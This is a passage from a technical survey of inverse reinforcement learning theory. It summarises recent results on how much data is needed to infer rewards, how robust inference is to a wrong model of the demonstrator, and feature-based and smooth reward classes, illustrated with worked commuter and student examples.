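Most observers can't place an expert in any state they like. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning from recorded data and also a learner that explores and asks the expert about the states it reaches. Some states may be almost impossible to reach this way, so they can't measure error by the worst case over all states. They pair each true reward with the estimated reward that has the same g and v, then compare a policy's value under the two, averaged over the states the policy visits.

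With few samples, an action's estimated reward could be too high, and a planner would then favor that action. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer samples. With high probability, no estimated reward then exceeds the true reward it is paired with. If the values are also accurate for a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward, the policy planned with the estimated reward is nearly optimal under it too.

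The table gives the main terms of the bounds for unrestricted rewards, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is an error in value, and the bounds count whole episodes.

| Data | Where the estimate is accurate | Enough episodes | Necessary episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own trajectories | Where the expert goes | H³S²/ε² | No separate bound |
| Recordings of another policy | Where a chosen policy goes | H⁴S²C/ε² | H²SC × min(S, A)/ε² |
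| The learner's own exploration | Where any policy can go | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² |

C measures how well the recordings cover the chosen policy. If the recorded policy takes each relevant action half as often as the chosen one, C is at most 2. If the chosen policy leads somewhere the recordings don't cover, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. Identifying the expert's actions adds a term that grows only as 1/ε, so at high accuracy most of the samples are again needed to learn the dynamics.

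The upper and lower bounds agree in S and A only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual. With 100 states and 4 actions, they differ by a factor of 25, in addition to factors of H. The exploration guarantee also formally applies only when ε is below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, far smaller than any error that matters in practice.

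Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because their rate for recorded data resembles the ordinary one apart from one factor, the logarithm of a covering number. For unrestricted rewards, this factor grows in proportion to S, so with 100 states IRL can require about a hundred times as many episodes. The 2023 lower bound shows that a factor of S is necessary with a simulator and the Hausdorff distance.

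A fairer comparison is with an agent that explores before it knows the reward and must then be able to plan for any reward. Earlier work on this problem found the same dependence on S and log(1/δ). Zhao and colleagues' exploring learner first runs an algorithm designed for this problem.

The covering number also shows how a simpler class can reduce the data needed. If the observer knows that the value function v is a weighted sum of five known functions, the factor of S drops to roughly five, up to logarithms. With 100 states, that cuts the data needed by a factor of about 20. The restriction applies to v, not to the reward, so a reward built from a few features doesn't automatically satisfy it.

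### Adding experts who make mistakes

More data from the optimal expert does not shrink the feasible set, but data from sub-optimal experts can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds people who do the task less well, such as a racing team's test drivers. The observer knows an upper limit ξ on how much less total reward each of them earns than the optimal expert.

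Suppose the first commuter goes to Work and stays, and a second one switches every time. The observer knows that the second commuter loses at most 5 compared with the first. Starting at Work, the second commuter leaves it 5.26 times, counting later departures at a discount, so the loss from each departure is at most 5/5.26 = 0.95. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first commuter's behaviour alone would allow a loss of up to 1.9. The true loss is 0.9.

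The second commuter gives no information about the penalty for staying at Home, because neither commuter stays there. The most informative extra expert behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses very little reward. An extra expert adds nothing if they behave identically to the optimal one, or if ξ is as large as the largest possible loss.

These constraints only limit how bad an action can be, so the zero reward still fits, as does any compatible reward multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The observer must also know ξ in the same units as the reward, which is a demanding requirement because the reward is unobserved.

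The extra experts also need more watching. For the optimal expert, it was enough to know which actions they take. For the others, the observer has to estimate how often they take each action, because the limit on an action's cost is ξ divided by how often the expert takes it. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of observations can grow as

q²S log(1/δ)/(ε²p),

where p is the smallest probability with which these experts take any of their actions, and q is the largest ξ divided by p. The result holds when q is below 1.

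With 100 states, ε = 0.1, 99% confidence, p = 0.05 and ξ = 0.04, this comes to about 590,000 observed actions, ignoring constants. A deterministic optimal expert whose policy doesn't change over time would need to be queried only 100 times. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves the best possible rate when q is at most 1. For experts who make worse mistakes, the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

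## From 2022: inference with a wrong model of the demonstrator

Data from people who make mistakes is useful only if the observer knows something about the mistakes. Most IRL methods assume a complete rule for how rewards produce behaviour. If that rule is wrong, it causes a different problem from ambiguity.

Suppose a student can spend each evening watching television, which is worth 1 immediately, or revising, which is worth 1.5 at the next step. The student is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so revising is worth 0.75 now and the student revises on 44% of evenings. An observer who knows the discount factor and the value of television can recover the 1.5 exactly from the 44%, so the reward for revising is not ambiguous. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead infers 0.83, and concludes that the student would prefer television even if both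 rewards were immediate. Observing more evenings only makes this observer more confident in 0.83. The wrong model also fits the 44% perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the data.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate treat the observer's model f and the true demonstrator g as functions from rewards to policies. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. Equivalence can mean having the same best policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct.

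If f meets that last requirement, it is robust to g exactly when the true demonstrator always acts as the assumed one would under some equivalent reward. A wrong noise level passes this test because it only rescales the learned reward. For the three standard models, the test gives the following conditions.

| Assumed demonstrator | Best policy still right if | Whole ranking still right if |
|---|---|---|
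| Boltzmann-rational | The true demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Exactly optimal | Never | Never |

Any error in the optimality model can make the inferred reward wrong, because an optimal policy shows only which policies are best.

The earlier commuter who gets −3.1 for leaving Work illustrates the difference between the two columns. A mistake loses this commuter 0.9 at Home and 5 at Work. If the commuter makes each mistake 10% of the time, regardless of the loss, an observer who assumes a Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 finds the best policy but infers that both mistakes lose 2.2. The observer therefore ranks switching at every step above staying at Home forever, although staying is better.

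The two noisy models aren't interchangeable either. Suppose a commuter makes a single trip, either to Work or to the Café. Work is worth 1 and offers one thing to do, while the Café is worth 0 and offers four drinks. With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum-causal-entropy commuter goes to the Café 59% of the time, because choosing among four drinks brings a randomness bonus of 1.39. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the Café is better than Work.

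### How far off the reward can be

To measure the size of an error, Skalse and Abate use the distance between rewards described earlier, which they call a STARC metric (for Standardised Reward Comparison):

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

Here c(R) is the shortest reward that differs from R only by shaping and redistribution over next states, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If c(R) is zero, it stays zero; otherwise, dividing it by its length leaves only its direction. When c(R) is nonzero for both rewards, the distance between them is the sine of half the angle between their directions, so a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees.

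Euclidean distance would be misleading because it puts rewards of 1 and 1,000 for being at Work far apart, although they rank all policies identically. It also puts rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 close together, although they rank policies in opposite orders. For the commuter who errs 10% of the time, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.56, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

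Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in the predicted behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred reward exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. No model whose policy varies continuously with the reward meets this condition. For example, the noisy commuter chooses Work 50.02% of the time if it is worth 0.001 more than Home, and 49.98% of the time if it is worth 0.001 less, so a tiny change in behaviour turns the inferred reward into its opposite. Estimating the policy from a limited sample can cause the same error, even with the right model.

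Few people are that close to indifferent about everything, so it seems reasonable to rule out very small rewards by setting a minimum length for c(R). Skalse and Abate show that a minimum length for R itself doesn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them long without changing the behaviour. The length of c(R) also needs an upper limit, because a demonstrator with enormous rewards acts almost optimally and barely reveals how bad the other actions are. With both limits, small enough changes in a noisy demonstrator's policy would cause only small errors in a finite world.

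So the negative result depends on including people whose options are worth almost the same to them. Suppose the reward depends only on the place. If Work is worth 1 more than Home, the commuter chooses Work 71% of the time, and an error of one percentage point in that frequency changes the estimated difference in reward by about 5%. If Work is worth 0.01 more, the commuter chooses Work 50.2% of the time, and the same error can reverse the sign of the estimated difference.

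### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for all three standard models, even the slightest error in the transition probabilities rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The same is true of an error in the discount factor, as long as actions can affect the next state.

They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where a person who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or down and right. One person might get a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another might get −1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 when they try to step right, and if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the two people behave identically. On a floor with good grip, where only straight moves happen, the first would go right and the second left.

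An observer who thinks the floor has good grip has to treat these two people the same way. Their true rewards are opposites on such a floor, with a distance of 1, so any reward the observer infers is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Judging the result on the slippery floor doesn't help, because the rewards for diagonal moves affect what is best on that floor, and the observer can't determine those rewards under a model in which diagonal moves never happen. The proof for discount factors is similar but uses shaping instead of redistribution.

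Both proofs need a large reward class, and an almost correct model guarantees less as the class gets richer. If the reward can't depend on the next state, two people can't differ in the way the slippery floor example requires. Skalse and Abate point out that their argument about wrong dynamics then no longer applies, although this doesn't guarantee robustness. If the commuter's reward depends only on the place, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers that Work is worth 1.8 more than Home, rather than 1 more, but the ranking of policies stays the same. For the student, where only one number is unknown, a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward. Assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5 gives 1.47 instead of 1.5.

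### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which a better model always gives a better guarantee. They consider rewards with parameters θ, which the observer estimates by maximum likelihood, and prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts the person's actions than their true probabilities would. It is averaged over the states the person visits, so errors in other states don't count. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of every action's probability, as a function of θ, to curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't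 make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

The maximum-causal-entropy commuter meets the condition if the only unknown is how much more Work is worth than Home, and this difference has a limit. With α = 1 and a limit of 1, 2/c is about 12. Suppose the difference is 1 and the model predicts that the commuter chooses Work 71% of the time, but the true figure is 69%. The bound then allows the estimated difference to be off by 0.112, and with unlimited data it is off by 0.111. With a limit of 10, 2/c rises to about 20,000, because a commuter who almost always chooses Work would behave nearly the same if Work were worth a little more or less.

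Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result for continuous actions. For any finite dataset, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error is more than half its maximum. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they argue is unlikely in practice. In their experiments with grid worlds and the video game Lunar Lander, small model errors didn't lead to large reward errors. These tests included simulated biases and one derived from real human play.

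Skalse and Abate object that the positive result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, measures distance between parameters instead of between rankings of policies, and relies on a condition that nobody has shown to be typical. The first objection is decisive for rich reward classes, because if some change in the parameters doesn't affect behaviour, there is no curvature in that direction and no positive c exists. The theorem therefore covers a reward with a few identifiable features but not an unrestricted reward table. Within that scope, it doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's results, which hold for the worst case over a much larger class.

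Experiments in *Human irrationality* also suggest that a model needn't be perfect. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse, both on randomly generated problems and in a driving simulation. But assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Accounting for short-sightedness helped even when the model assumed the wrong kind. The student example illustrates why, since an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.6 estimates that revising is worth 1.25, which is too low but correctly above the value of television.

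### Hidden beliefs and distant goals

A reward for being at Work affects the person's next choice, but a reward for something years away affects today's choices only through the person's beliefs, memory and patience. To infer the distant reward, the observer has to model all three correctly.

Someone who types the wrong password three times has probably forgotten it, but an observer who assumes they know the password would conclude that they don't want to log in. The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this second mistake can be catastrophic for inference.

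Procrastination is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A person with nine days to write an application may leave it until the last day, even if they care about it a great deal. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. An observer who allows for random mistakes but not for procrastination becomes more certain each day that the person doesn't care.

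All three standard models use a constant discount factor, but Skalse and Abate note that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Suppose someone values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its full value. An observer who fits a constant discount factor to this person's choices about tomorrow gets 0.91 per day. The person values a goal 100 days away at 9% of its full value, but the observer's model predicts 0.007%. To explain why the person works towards the goal, the observer has to infer that its full value is about 1,250 times what it really is.

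Long plans can also lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone revises for 99 days and takes an exam on the hundredth. The theory that they enjoy revising predicts 99 days correctly. The theory that they want to pass predicts all 100 if it models their planning perfectly, but only 98 if it wrongly expects two days off. In that case, an observer who picks the theory with the most accurate predictions picks the wrong one. Incomplete records make this worse. For example, a browsing history might show months of reading course notes but not the exam.

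### Limiting the cost of mistakes

An observer can avoid modelling how people make mistakes by limiting how much the mistakes cost. Poiani and colleagues did this with an optimal expert and several weaker ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do it without the optimal expert. Their observer declares a limit ε_k for each demonstrator k and keeps every reward r that satisfies

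max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for all k,

where d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy, scaled to sum to one, and the maximum is over all possible occupancies. The left-hand side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. To fix the scale, the theory considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator never makes this set larger. It always makes the set smaller if the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and the new demonstrator's limit is below α divided by the number of pairs visited so far. With 100 visited pairs and a share of 10%, this guarantee requires a limit below 0.001. In a world with 2,000 pairs, where the average reward is 0.0005, such a limit allows a shortfall of at most twice the average reward per step.

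Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy under the true reward is close to optimal under every remaining reward if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and the limits on their shortfalls are small. The same can be true when every demonstrator is poor, if together they cover enough of the task. This second guarantee needs limits close to the true shortfalls because, roughly, a demonstrator already at their limit rules out any reward that would make their shortfall larger.

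The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries the agent to another square. In one version, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, different for each. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories, and every limit was 0.1. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

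| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| First version, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Second version, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Second version, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second version is the stronger test because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. The maximum-entropy method hardly improved, since it fits a reward to the combined behaviour of people who all make many mistakes.

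A low score on this measure isn't enough, because a constant reward scores a perfect 0 and also satisfies all the limits. Among the rewards that satisfy the limits, Kim and colleagues therefore choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. This requires knowing that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators.

The method also assumes the declared limits are correct. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while an overly generous one only leaves more rewards in the set. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to judge performance.

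## From 2024: data requirements when rewards are built from features or flexible functions

The portal grid in that test had only 400 squares, few enough to give each its own rewards. This isn't practical for a city with a million places. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues showed that describing places by a few features doesn't alone solve this problem for the feasible reward set. The data needed still depends on the number of places, even if the features describe the dynamics as well as the reward.

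The setting is a linear MDP. The observer knows d features of every state-action pair, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features, with unknown weights. What the observer learns about the dynamics from one state-action pair therefore carries over to pairs with similar features. Even so, any algorithm that estimates the feasible set accurately can need as many observations of the expert as a constant fraction of the number of states. This is true even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the observer can ask about any state.

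### One exception in a million streets

For example, suppose someone starts each day in a random one of a million streets and makes a single decision, to turn towards the park or towards the main road. The only feature is 1 for the park and −1 for the main road, and the reward is θ times the feature, with θ between −1 and 1. If the person turns towards the park in every street, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If they turn towards the main road in just one street, only θ = 0 fits, because both turns must then be equally good. An observer who misses that street infers the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of only 0, so the set is off by 1. To be sure of finding that street, the observer must check all million.

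Features do reduce the data needed to learn the dynamics. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, Lazzati and colleagues can estimate the feasible set from a number of exploration episodes that doesn't depend on the number of states. Learning the policy is still hard, because a single unexpected choice by the expert can eliminate almost every reward.

### Reward compatibility

The exception should hardly matter. With θ = 1, the person loses 2 on one day in a million, or 0.000002 per day on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a number, the non-compatibility of a reward r:

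C(r) = J⋆(r) − J^E(r).

Here J⋆(r) is the best achievable value under r, and J^E(r) is the value of the expert's policy under r. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with C(r) = 0. In the paper's example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, and always takes the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
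| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup much better than the rest | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards alike, although the second is almost right.

The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the optimal value J⋆(r) and the expert's value J^E(r) separately. It first explores the environment, without using the demonstrations, until it can plan well for any reward in the class. It also averages the expert's feature totals over the demonstrations. Given a candidate reward, it computes J⋆(r) by planning and J^E(r) as a weighted sum of the averaged totals, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. If the estimated difference is accurate to within ε, the algorithm can misjudge only rewards whose true non-compatibility is within ε of the threshold.

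The table shows how much data is sufficient for a horizon of H = 10, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic terms.

| Data | Order of the bound | d = 10 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | 4.6 million | 4.6 billion |
| Exploration episodes | (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) | 1.5 billion | 10¹⁵ |

The number of states does not appear in either row. For unrestricted rewards in a finite world with a million states and four actions, the corresponding rate gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ exploration episodes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this finite-world rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but they have no lower bound for linear MDPs, so the numbers in the table may be higher than necessary.

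However, CATY-IRL checks rewards one at a time and never describes the whole set, so someone has to propose the candidates. The zero reward always passes. A reward that passes can also be dangerous to optimise. The reward in the last row of the muffin table has a non-compatibility of only 0.01, but an agent that maximises it serves the soup, which the expert hates, and loses 2 under the true reward. A feasible reward with a single best action would at least have led the agent to choose the muffin. The guarantee also depends on linear dynamics, an assumption that Lazzati and colleagues consider too strong for most real applications.

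### The curvature of the loss

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how accurately an observer can estimate one set of weights. Their main results assume a linear reward with d known features, a fixed horizon and known dynamics. The observer models the demonstrator as a maximum-causal-entropy agent, with weight α on the bonus for randomness, and minimises the loss

L(θ) = J(θ) − θ·φ̂.

J(θ) is the most reward that an agent with weights θ can achieve, including the bonus. φ̂ is the list of average feature totals in the demonstrations. As in earlier maximum-entropy methods, the best weights make the predicted feature totals match the demonstrated ones.

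The accuracy of those weights depends on the loss's second derivatives, which form a d-by-d curvature matrix K. The demonstrations enter the loss only through a term linear in θ, so K doesn't depend on them. In a deterministic world, K is the covariance matrix of the agent's feature totals, divided by α. The loss curves sharply in directions where the agent's choices make the totals vary a lot, and is almost flat in directions where they barely vary.

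Suppose n demonstrations give feature totals that are off by a random vector e. The minimum of the loss then moves by about K⁻¹e. If we weight the squared error in θ by the curvature, we get

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ K (θ̂ − θ) ≈ eᵀK⁻¹e,

which averages d⋆/n, where d⋆ is the trace of ΣK⁻¹ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals in a single demonstration. This d⋆ is the effective dimension. If the world is deterministic and the demonstrator model is correct, Σ equals αK, so ΣK⁻¹ is α times the identity matrix and d⋆ = αd. The weighted squared error is then about αd/n.

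Suppose a commuter chooses once a day between Work and Home, with α = 1, and Work is worth 0.9 more than Home. They choose Work 71% of the time, and the curvature is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21. After 1,000 days, the weighted squared error averages 0.001. Dividing by 0.21 gives an ordinary squared error of 0.0049, so the estimate of 0.9 is typically off by 0.07.

Classical statistics gives this formula only in the limit of unlimited data. For a finite sample, the estimate might fall where the loss is much flatter than at the true weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out by proving that the curvature can't change too quickly as the weights change, so near the true weights it stays within a factor of 2.7 of its value there. With enough demonstrations, the weighted squared error is then of order αd/n with high probability.

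They call this a fast rate because the error in predicted behaviour also falls as d/n. They measure that error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned policy's. Halving this divergence takes twice as many demonstrations, whereas earlier IRL bounds for the excess loss required four times as many. The squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, so halving the weight error itself still takes four times as many demonstrations.

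No estimator can improve on αd/n by more than a constant factor in the deterministic case. To prove this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour place at least 8^d possible weight vectors in a tiny region, just far enough apart that a more accurate estimate would reveal which one is correct. Identifying the correct vector takes at least 3d bits, but the demonstrations provide at most d/4 bits. Because the region is so small, the lower bound applies even if the observer already knows the weights almost exactly. The lower bound's constant is about 0.00015, while the upper bound's is about 37 at 95% confidence. The proofs therefore determine how the error scales much more precisely than how large it is. The classical formula gives a constant of 1 for very large samples.

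### Features that nearly overlap

We divide the weighted error by λ, the smallest curvature in any direction, to get an ordinary squared error in the weights of at most order αd/(λn). The table shows how many demonstrations this bound gives for an error vector of length 0.1, with α = 1 and constant factors ignored.

| Features | Smallest curvature 1 | Smallest curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
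| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

So ten features with poor curvature can need as much data as a thousand features with good curvature.

Curvature is low when features are highly correlated. Suppose the features are "at work" and "with colleagues", and their totals each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. With α = 1, the curvature is 1.99 if both weights rise together, but 0.01 if one rises while the other falls by the same amount. The observer quickly learns how much the person values the two together, but needs about 200 times as many demonstrations to learn the difference between the weights equally well. That difference hardly affects predictions while the two features occur together, but it matters a great deal once the person can work from home.

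Curvature is also low when the demonstrator almost always makes the same choice. If Work is worth 5 more than Home, the commuter chooses it 99.3% of the time and the curvature is only 0.0066. After 1,000 days, the typical error is 0.39 instead of 0.07.

The right-hand column of the table shows the worst case, in which the curvature is 0.01 in every direction. If it is 0.01 in one direction and 1 in all the others, the classical formula gives about 10,900 demonstrations for 10 features and 1.01 million for 10,000. One overlapping pair therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about ten when there are 10 features, but adds only 1% when there are 10,000.

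A curvature of 1 in each of 10,000 directions is possible only if the feature totals can be large. The curvatures add up to the total variance of the feature totals divided by α, so the vector of feature totals must be able to reach a length of at least 100. If its length can't exceed 1, the average curvature is at most 1/10,000, and the data needed grows at least as fast as d² instead of d. With 10,000 features, the same accuracy then takes at least 10 billion demonstrations.

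The finite-sample theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations. In a deterministic world, its formula gives a minimum of about 4d² for d features, leaving out further constants and a logarithm. That is 400 demonstrations for 10 features and 400 million for 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the second row of the table, which extrapolates from the classical formula. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have another version without this minimum, but its error bound is larger by a factor that grows with the size of the weights and features.

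### Luck in the demonstrations

When transitions are random, the effective dimension can exceed αd. Suppose the commuter sets off for Work on half the days and the train fails half the time. With α = 1 and one feature for being at Work, the effective dimension is 3 instead of 1. This is because the loss compares the actual number of arrivals with the predicted number, and much of the variation in arrivals comes from train failures, which don't depend on the commuter's preferences.

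An observer could avoid this by choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. The effective dimension of that method is d, however unreliable the train is. But its loss can have several local minima, which makes the best reward hard to find. In a two-step example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the loss is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any method for random worlds is both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even with finitely many states.

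The upper bounds also hold if the demonstrator isn't a maximum-causal-entropy agent. The estimate then approaches the weights that fit best, which need not be the demonstrator's true weights.

### Fitting the policy instead

An observer who only wants to imitate someone can skip the reward and use behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their rate with a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, who obtained a rate of d/n for cloning when the logarithms of the action probabilities are weighted sums of d features, up to normalisation. The two rates are the same, so the method with fewer parameters to learn needs less data.

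For someone who wants to get to Work in a city with a million places, a reward with one feature may be enough. The policy is much more complicated, because the right direction depends on where the person is. With four actions, an unrestricted policy table has three million free numbers. The policy is the simpler description for someone who turns left 80% of the time at every junction, since it takes only one number, while a reward based on places might never produce that behavior.

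Cloning is also a special case of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising their loss over rewards of the form α log π(a | s), the empty rewards from earlier. IRL can need less data than cloning because a short list of features excludes most of these rewards, but IRL also requires knowledge of the dynamics.

### When nobody has listed the features

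Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward has a simple structure but don't require a list of features. Their demonstrator is a maximum-causal-entropy agent with a fixed horizon, and the reward can change at every step, as when someone explores for a while, gets thirsty and looks for water, then goes home. The usual ambiguity is one free number per state at each step, which in their 5-by-5 grid with five actions and 50 steps leaves 1,250 of the reward's 6,250 dimensions undetermined.

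The first assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards to find the longest period that a single reward can explain, then starts a new period and repeats. No other explanation can reach further back with the same number of periods, so the result has the fewest possible changes, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time. This guarantee requires the exact policy. It doesn't ensure that the person's real reward changed as rarely as possible, or that only one reward fits within each period.

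The second assumption is that the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few unknown features. If we write the reward at each step as a column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a common substitute. They don't prove that this finds the smallest number of features. In tests that started from the exact policy, the learned reward still predicted behaviour well in grids with added walls or sticky squares.

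With limited data, Shehab and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated policy, but not in the inferred reward. If an action has a probability of at least 10%, the error in the logarithm of its estimated probability is at most 0.75 after 1,000 visits to a given square at a given step, and at most 0.045 after 100,000 visits, each with 95% confidence. They also tested how much data the first algorithm needs when the reward changes five times. They scored how well the inferred periods matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the average result of random guessing.

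| Demonstrations | Changes found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 million | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8 million | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Eight million demonstrations is a lot for 25 squares. The observer estimates the policy separately for every square and step, a total of 5,000 free numbers, some of them for squares that the demonstrator rarely visits at a given time. The assumption of few changes removes much of the ambiguity, but the observer applies it only after estimating the policy, so it doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed for that estimate.

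### Smoothness in place of features

In many problems, a state is a list of continuous measurements, such as position, speed and fuel. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) handle such problems without features. They assume that the soft Q-function varies smoothly with the state, and measure its smoothness by k, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. From here on, d is the number of measurements in a state, not the number of reward weights.

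The behaviour of a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator determines the reward only up to a free function of the state, so they normalise by choosing the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits. Exactly one reward meets this condition. For the noisy commuter in the Home and Work world, with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the following rewards.

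| Action | True reward | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 0 | −0.67 |
| Switch at Home | 0 | −0.17 |
| Stay at Work | 1 | 0.27 |
| Switch at Work | 1 | −0.22 |

In the second column, staying at Work is the most pleasant option, which seems sensible, but leaving Work is unpleasant, although the commuter doesn't mind leaving. More data brings the estimate closer to this column rather than to the true reward.

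The method fits the policy by maximum likelihood, takes α times its logarithm, and removes everything a shaping term could account for. This last step is a projection, which can't make errors larger on average, so the estimated reward is at least as accurate as the estimate of α log π. The problem therefore reduces to estimating a policy.

For smooth Q-functions, the average squared error in the reward is of order

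N^(−2k/(2k + d)),

up to logarithms, where N is the number of recorded steps in one long trajectory. The bound also depends on how quickly the process forgets its starting point, because consecutive steps contain overlapping information. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, even for an observer who already knows the shaping term. A better method therefore can't improve the exponent without stronger assumptions.

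The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the typical error when k = 2. With a fixed list of features, the factor would be 4 in every row.

| Measurements in a state | Factor of extra data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 128 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

More smoothness can compensate for more measurements. With 100 measurements and k = 50, the factor falls to 16. But few people would be confident that a preference over 100 measurements is that smooth.

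The upper bound uses sparse neural networks, in which most connections are zero, to represent the policy. Their size depends on N. The theorem applies to whichever of these networks fits the data best, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds that network. The bound also averages the error over the states the demonstrator visits, so a reward can be badly wrong in other states.

The projection requires the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's visit frequencies. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues use a second method that estimates them from the trajectory and approximates functions of the state by p simpler functions. The approximation adds an error of order p^(−k/d). With k = 2 and d = 10 measurements, halving that error takes 32 times as many simpler functions.

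### A classifier and some regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a method called GenPQR that works with any standard classifier and regression method. It also assumes a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator and starts by fixing a normalisation,

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Here μ is a reference policy and g is the average reward μ would earn in each state. The economists' reference action is the special case in which μ always takes the same action.

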